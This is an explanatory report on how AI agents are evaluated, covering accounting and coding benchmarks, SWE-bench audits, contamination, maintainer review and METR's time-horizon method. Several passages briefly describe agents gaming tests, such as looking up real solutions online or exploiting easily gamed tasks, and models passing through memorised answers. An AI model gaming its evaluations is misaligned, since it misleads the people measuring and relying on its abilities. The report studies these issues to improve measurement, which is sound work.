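# How AI agents perform on real work: public benchmarks and documented cases

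## What counts as a test of real autonomous work

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a set of files, until it determines that the job is finished. A language model on its own responds to text with text and then stops, whereas an agent can open a client's ledger, correct an entry, save the file and draft the covering email. Developers sell agents for programming, research and customer service, and researchers have published many tests of how well agents do such work by themselves. Some of these tests resemble an exam question and others a week in a job, but both kinds usually report their results as a percentage, so the scores don't show how much the tests differ.

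### How an agent works

A model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Researchers call this software the harness (some say "scaffold"). It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model's output names, feeds the result back as new text, and enforces limits on time or cost. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the agent as the model and the harness together, and the workspace as the files, applications, records and other people within the agent's reach.

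*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from one run that illustrate the loop. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, comes from the data company Mercor and the finance-software company Ramp. In this run, the agent had to reconcile an invented law firm's record of client cost advances (money the firm pays out for clients and expects to recover) with its general ledger, and find any costs in the wrong category. The brief did not include a list of files.

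So the model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, began by calling a tool that lists them. The harness ran the call and added the listing to the accumulated text that the model would read on its next turn, and it handled every later call the same way. In the third turn the model requested five sheets of the relevant workbook, and in the fourth it requested the closing balances and a settlement summary. By the thirteenth it was writing a short program to search the ledger for misplaced bills. In the nineteenth turn, after 41 tool calls, the model wrote a message that called no tool. This harness treats such a message as the final answer, so the run ended.

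The agent got the main point wrong. It reported that the accounts agreed and that only a few labels needed changing, but the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense instead of an advance. Nothing in the loop flagged the error. An agent stops when the model's output ends the job or when it reaches a limit (here 500 steps or 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write), whether or not the work is right.

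Harnesses differ widely in the tools they give a model. Benchek and colleagues supplied 91 tools for files, mail, spreadsheets and accounting software, while Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, supplied only a command line. The choice of harness can limit how well a model performs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that one harness for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance design and media projects, ran on Linux. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so models had to use a weaker free program. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also stresses.

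### Five questions to ask of a test

A capability test checks one skill in isolation, such as answering an exam question or writing one function. An end-to-end task is a whole job, from the client's or employer's brief to the finished product. Many tests fall between the two. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient that runs from single questions, through chat and agent benchmarks, to a handful of long tasks in real settings, and deliberately draws no hard line along it. Five questions are enough to place most tests: where did the task come from, how much context does the agent receive, who judges the result, are other people or live systems involved, and does a mistake have consequences?

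Tasks in the Remote Labor Index are projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. Professionals devised the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark across 44 occupations, and for APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic because its projects were done for real clients. Its sample is still skewed, because the organisers included only projects whose output a rater can judge by eye or ear. Benchek and colleagues selected tasks on which three leading models had scored low. None of these collections is a representative sample of the work anyone does in a week.

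The origin of the tasks also affects contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Kapoor and colleagues note that close paraphrases of test tasks also leak into training data. Benchek and colleagues guard against contamination by inventing every document and keeping the 160 scored tasks private.

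Tests most often make agents look more capable than they are by simplifying the context they work in. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply what the task needs and little else. APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and half-finished projects for unrelated clients, so the agent has to find the right material. Even there, Brand and Burnham observe, the agent works without the company policies and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. Missing context can also put an agent at a disadvantage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, acknowledges that its agents, and the people it times for comparison, know much less about each task than a professional in the job would.

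The judge may be a program, a language model, an expert or a paying client. Programs are cheap and consistent, but Anthropic warns that they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. For open-ended work, most researchers write a rubric, a checklist of requirements for the deliverable (the finished file, program, report or design). One line of the rubric for the law-firm task requires the answer to state the $23,500 total. Often an automated judge, a language model that takes the place of a human expert, then marks the other model's work against the rubric. Benchek and colleagues checked their automated judge against three experts on 1,687 rubric lines and found that it matched the experts' majority verdict on 97.1% of them. That is good agreement, but it covers only what the rubric lists. Huang and colleagues caution that a workpaper can meet every line of their rubric and still contain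 errors elsewhere.

The evidence the judge sees also matters. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, an assessment can draw on the task, the workspace before and after, the record of actions and the outcome. The automated judge for *APEX-Accounting* receives only the task, one rubric line and the agent's final message. That would be too little for some jobs. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, and the proper check is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

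GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all consist of one-shot jobs, in which the agent gets a single brief and hands in a single result. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts this with workplaces, where tasks depend on other tasks and goals change as people talk. On live websites, an agent that could do the job may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can understate ability as well as overstate it.

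The consequence of an error in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) is a lost mark. If a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, guessing is the best strategy. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical question-answering, where always guessing raises test accuracy but makes clinical advice worse.

### One tax client, three tests

A researcher could build at least three kinds of test around a single parent with two jobs who files US taxes as head of household and has a taxable income of $26,000.

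| | Question about tax rules | Folder of client records | Live case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Invented taxpayer | Invented client with invented files | A client who needs a return |
| Context | Every figure, already labelled | Nearly all the papers, some irrelevant | Whatever the client has sent so far |
| Judge | Program with an answer key | Rubric and automated judge | The client, later the tax authority |
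| Other people, live systems | None | None | Client, employers, filing system |
| Cost of a mistake | A mark | A mark | Overpayment, or penalties and interest |

In the oldest form of test, a model answers a set question. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the model receives the text of the statutes and a short made-up case, and is told to calculate the tax. *TaxCalcBench*, by Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), uses 51 invented taxpayers and supplies each one's figures in labelled fields. The calculation still takes some skill. Official instructions tell anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to read the tax from a printed table, which gives $2,792 for one of these taxpayers. Applying the percentage brackets gives $2,789, which Bock and colleagues mark wrong. *Law And Order* (2026) uses the same 51 cases to test models as recent as GPT-6 and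 Claude Fable 5.1. Bock and colleagues describe filing a return as collecting documents, entering their contents and calculating the result. Their test covers only the calculation and assumes that the first two steps have been done perfectly.

Giving the agent a folder of records restores part of that work. The agent would have to find both wage statements among other papers, notice which childcare receipts count, and prepare the return. In a similar published test, from auditing, Huang and colleagues generate invented companies with an average of 179 files each, including ledgers from the client, confirmations from banks and blank templates. One brief tells the agent, in three short sentences, to complete the cash workpaper from three named folders, follow the procedures in it and save the file. The agent cannot write to the client or the bank. The folders contain some gaps and inconsistencies,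 as real ones do, but the rubric skips the parts of a workpaper that these affect, so that agents do not lose marks for faults in the material. As a result, the score provides little information about what an agent does when a paper is missing.

In the live case, one employer has not sent a wage statement, the client is slow to reply, and the filing deadline is a week away. Someone has to notice the gap, ask for the document, ask again, and then decide whether to wait, seek an extension or file on an estimate that the client accepts. Benchek and colleagues excluded this kind of judgment from their benchmark, and they say that staff accountants constantly need to know when to ask instead of assuming. Errors in the live case also affect a real client, who loses money if too much income is reported and can face penalties, interest and legal trouble if too little is reported.

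Live work also has limits as a test. Nobody has an answer key. For example, Bock and colleagues note that the tax authority does not keep its own program for computing returns. Researchers also cannot rank two models from one live case, because they cannot give a second agent the same week with the same client.

### Difficulty, length and freedom

How hard a task is, how long an agent runs and how much it may do without approval are different things, though people often confuse them. Difficulty is commonly measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's "time horizon" is based on this measure, but readers regularly mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. METR (2026) has had to correct this mistake, and adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A long run may also involve nothing hard. Xu and colleagues distinguish both difficulty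 and running time from how long the agent stays responsible. An agent that keeps a service within its limits may run briefly once a week but be responsible for the service all quarter, while an agent that runs for many hours may have no further responsibility once it submits a file.

People decide how freely an agent may act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and an observer watches. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can be left to do a simple chore on its own. For the tax client, the same agent could prepare the same return and either leave it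 for an accountant to check or send it to the government.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. In a typical benchmark run, nobody approves the agent's steps, so it appears fully autonomous, but those steps change nothing outside the sandbox. In unsupervised deployment, an agent's actions take effect before anyone has checked them. A benchmark score is at best indirect evidence about unsupervised deployment.

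### The kinds of evidence

Benchmarks let anyone rerun the same tasks on a new model, though Anthropic warns that they can give false confidence when the tasks do not match real use. A simulated workplace adds customers or colleagues, often played by a second language model, and can test whether an agent asks them questions and waits for replies. However, the simulated people may be more orderly than real ones. Controlled experiments, which assign people or agents to different conditions and compare the results, give the best evidence about cause, but they are slow and cover few kinds of work.

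Usage records, the logs of agents in everyday use, contain large numbers of real requests but seldom show whether the results were correct. A case report follows one project or deployment with no comparison group. It can cover jobs too long or expensive for any benchmark and prove that an agent completed one, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. If people helped along the way, it can also be unclear how much of the result was due to the agent. Accident reports describe how failures unfold and the damage they cause, but do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

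Chance affects all of these. An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so careful researchers repeat each task and sometimes report pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts. The score also depends on which tasks were chosen, and a confidence interval estimates how much. To compute one, Benchek and colleagues draw 160 tasks at random from their 160, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of those scores gives the 95% confidence interval. A wide interval means that a few different tasks could have changed the score a lot. The interval doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble real work, however narrow it is.

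## Software benchmarks scored by tests and by maintainers

Software is easier to grade automatically than most work because anyone can run a program and check whether it does what it should. For several years the best-known test of coding agents was SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and change, mostly on GitHub. Users report bugs there by filing issues, and programmers submit patches, or sets of changes to the code, in pull requests. The project's maintainers, who control what goes into the code, then merge the patch into the main version or ask for changes.

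### One bug report, from complaint to score

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 projects in the full benchmark, including 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One Django problem began with a report that the software accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checks each username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, so these usernames passed the check.

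A programmer had already fixed this by replacing the `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. The pattern occurs twice in the code, once for names in plain English letters and once for names in any alphabet, so the fix changes two lines.

In the benchmark task based on this history, the agent receives the code as it stood before the fix and the text of the report, but not the programmer's patch or the tests. It has to find the username check among Django's many files, work out why its pattern accepts the line break, and fix the check.

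OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how solutions are scored. Every problem comes with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. For the Django bug, such a test would submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django refuses it. The second set passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to catch changes that break something else, such as making Django refuse ordinary names. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and nobody reads the code. If the tests cover both patterns, an agent that corrects just one scores nothing.

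### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original problems were unfair. Their tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, checked details that the reports left out, or failed because of the Python version on the machine. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

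By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures. It took the 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

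In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the report, so a working fix that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour not described in the report. The human patch for one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the report of only one.

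The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated a much lower rate of 5% to 10%.

Those 82 problems make very high scores hard to interpret. A model that passed all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That score requires passing at least 57 of the 82 problems, which OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model might do that by using the project's conventions to guess what the tests require, or by having seen the answers.

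OpenAI found evidence that models had already seen answers to some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new option called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and placed it in roughly the right release of Django, which suggests that the model had learned of it from Django's release notes.

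OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, with up to 15 attempts per problem to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced details of some fixes or reports. Given only the username problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the report's content and the exact two-line fix. GPT-5 had access to the correct patches and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for leaks.

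These transcripts prove that the models had been exposed to some of the material, but not how many points any model gained from it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to criticize SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence showed that its own model had been exposed too, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

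### Paid jobs and longer patches

By then, researchers had tried to build a benchmark closer to a programmer's job. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) used more than 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in all, and reported how much of that money a model would have earned. For the coding jobs, engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application as a user would, so the results depend less on what the programmer named a function. In the remaining jobs, the model chose among freelancers' proposals, as a manager would, and earned the fee if it picked the same one as the real manager.

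The data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) using SWE-bench's method, but with larger problems that are harder to memorise. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and the human solutions average 107 lines across four files. The 731 public problems cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the problems, Scale AI took public code only from projects whose licences are likely to deter AI developers from using it. A further 276 problems use bought-in or private code from start-ups. Human experts rewrote vague reports as clear statements with lists of requirements.

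When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model on the public problems, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of them, though it and its rivals were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the problems from the start-ups' private code. Eight months later, the best score on the public problems was 80.3%.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, but later in 2026 it audited Pro as well. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public problems as suspect. After agents investigated each flagged problem, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per problem, working in parallel, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

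Many tests were again too strict, which lowered scores, but the engineers also judged that for 9.4% of the benchmark the main fault was tests too thin to catch an incomplete fix, which raised them. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to taking tests from pull requests. Programmers write those tests to check their own change, often after long discussion with maintainers, and don't intend them to judge every possible solution. Scale AI used larger tasks and clearer instructions, but the difficulty remained because its tests came from the same kind of source.

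### Showing the code to maintainers

METR examined whether code that passes the tests is useful to the project. In a small comparison in 2025, its staff ran the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches for 18 tasks, which were much larger than typical SWE-bench problems, and also reviewed the patches. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but the reviewers found none of its patches ready to merge as submitted.

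For the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four real maintainers to review 296 patches for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

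Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have gone into the project. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

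The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some had poor code quality because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some fixed the reported bug but broke other code. Others passed every test but did not properly fix the bug. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more of these failed fixes. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was markedly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

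To test whether maintainers were rejecting patches only because they lacked finishing touches, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half of their automatic scores.

OpenAI found many tests that reject good code. METR showed maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Both findings can hold for the same benchmark because the samples differ. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, while METR's 27 problems came from three projects and were not a random selection. The benchmark's tests can reject some good patches and also pass many unusable ones.

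METR cautions that the rejections do not prove the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might well require.

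The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell the project's standards from that person's. Acceptance also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, but that result weakened when METR changed which models it included. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rejection rate of about half may not apply to the models of November 2026.

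### Benchmarks in use by November 2026

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed a benchmark to score patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also decided in advance which requirements, called "blockers", a patch had to meet or they would refuse it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. One that passes them all is scored by how many of the rubric's requirements it meets, with more weight for the important ones.

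Ordinary tests still check whether the code works, and other checks cover things that SWE-bench did not measure. The marking software runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they have to fail, since a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. It also limits which files the agent may change and by how much. An automated judge assesses readability and fit with the project's style. Before the reference tests run, a language model adapts them to the names the agent chose, to avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

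At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because the projects are public, an agent with internet access might game the test by finding the real solution instead of writing one. An early revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, therefore permits ordinary online research but gives zero to any run that consults a source containing the solution.

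On FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, Anthropic reports that its own models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.1% and 45.5%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. OpenAI reports that its own GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of its GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

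Under the original scoring rules, 49.1% would be an average score, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Blocked patches count as zero in that average, and acceptable ones often get less than full marks. If version 2.0 keeps those rules, the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. Maintainers write the criteria beforehand, but software and automated judges apply them, so a maintainer doesn't look at each patch.

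FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, tests much longer work. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents in the first version ran for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of the tasks. Version 2, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists examples such as training a model to forecast the weather and rewriting git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in another programming language. Every model works in the same simple harness and attempts each task five times. Each attempt earns between 0 and 100%, and the headline score is the average.

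Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Attempts can earn partial credit, so Fable 5.2 did not necessarily complete 70% of the tasks. The benchmark has only 34 tasks, each worth about three points, so Fable 5.2's lead over Astra amounts to about one and a half tasks, and a different selection of tasks could change the order.

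Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers work at the command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. Earlier versions tested the final state of the machine, regardless of how the agent had reached it. Scores on version 4.0 have climbed quickly. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1* reports 42% for Fable 5 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 then reached 67.6%, barely ahead of the cheaper Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Anthropic's own figures, cited in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

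Safety settings also affect these scores. TechSpot reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, five points more than Fable 5.1, which has tighter restrictions. A low score on a coding task can therefore reflect the developer's restrictions as well as the model's ability.

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs. They can run the original program but cannot see its source code, and tests compare the copy's output with the original's. The original program defines the correct behaviour, which avoids the argument over vague bug reports but also gives agents a specification more complete than most programmers get.

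### Working code and acceptable code

A patch that passes a fair set of tests works correctly in the cases they try and doesn't break the older features they cover. For the Django bug, that is nearly all a reviewer needs to know, because the fix is only two characters long in each of two places. Larger changes can be written in many ways that produce the same behaviour, and some of them cause trouble later.

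For example, one FrontierCode task involved a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The brief told the agent to route all of them through a single new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. For now, the user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if the maintainers later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

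The brief did not mention multi-line warnings. If a SWE-bench test had enforced such a detail, OpenAI's auditors might well have listed the test as too strict. Lu and colleagues instead expect an agent to work out what the maintainer wants from the same context that a human contributor would have. The two groups disagree about what the agent's job is. If the job is to make the program behave as described, an unstated requirement is a defect in the test. But contributing to a project that other people will have to maintain includes picking up unstated requirements, so if that is the job, a benchmark that removes them leaves out some of the difficulty.

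The choice of scoring method can change which model looks best. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic rate for solutions that work and a "tasteful" rate that also accounts for design preferences and an automated judge's verdict on taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both rates for the models of July 2026.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
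|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 comes first on one measure and last on the other. A company that wants a throwaway script might reasonably choose it, while the maintainers of a large project would have reason to prefer Fable 5. The second column depends on an automated judge's idea of good design, and other reviewers might judge differently. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

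## Measuring agents by how long the task takes a person

A score of 49% on one coding benchmark is not comparable to 70% on another, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Researchers also need a new benchmark once models pass nearly all the tasks in an old one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed a common scale, the time each task takes a skilled person. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

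How long a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would pass it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, suggests this was because agents often had the skills for each step of a job but had trouble stringing many steps together.

### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with complete instructions and a program that can score the result. Each must also be one coherent piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can count as a long task, because each fix may reveal a problem that only someone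 who knows what has already been tried can understand.

Next, METR times professionals doing the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and are asked to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

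The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, stopping when it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the test, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the chance is one half whatever the value of b. The fitting procedure looks for the h and b that best match the agent's passes and failures. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the result is a logistic curve, an S shape that starts near 100% for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step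 as going from ten to 20. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve at those heights.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^b equals 1/4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. With t = 70 minutes and h = 720 minutes, b is ln 4 / ln(720/70), or about 0.6. The formula then predicts success rates of about 93% on ten-minute tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. These percentages are calculated from the fitted curve, not observed directly.

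A value of 0.6 makes the slope gentle, so the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) fall by only about a third each time the task length doubles. If the agent instead ran the same risk of making a mistake that fails the task in every minute's worth of human work, a 12-hour horizon would imply 80% success on tasks of almost four hours, much longer than 70 minutes. Either the agent fails a fair number of short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, or the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

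The curve's shape seems to be part of the explanation. A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about eight hours and its 80% horizon about two hours 20 minutes, shrinking the gap between them from tenfold to about threefold.

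The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, and METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR computes the interval by resampling, much as Benchek and colleagues did for their accounting tasks, but it resamples families of related tasks and individual runs as well as single tasks. To locate the 50% point precisely, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection.

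An agent can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. By METR's original estimate, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

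### From one hour to sixteen

The 2025 study estimated a horizon of just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the newest models. Across models released since 2019, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228 and called the new set Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could easily game the task. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including the five below. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

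| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models came out lower than before and the newer ones higher, so progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks it includes. The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

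METR also changed the software that runs its tests. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, though METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

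In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That was still twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was only two months older. An increase from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later means the horizon doubled about every three months. But if the true figure for Opus 4.6 lies elsewhere in its interval, the doubling time could be anywhere from about two months to about five. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration may be real or a statistical accident.

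Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart may exaggerate how much they improved in those years. The growth since then has been above that range and needs another explanation.

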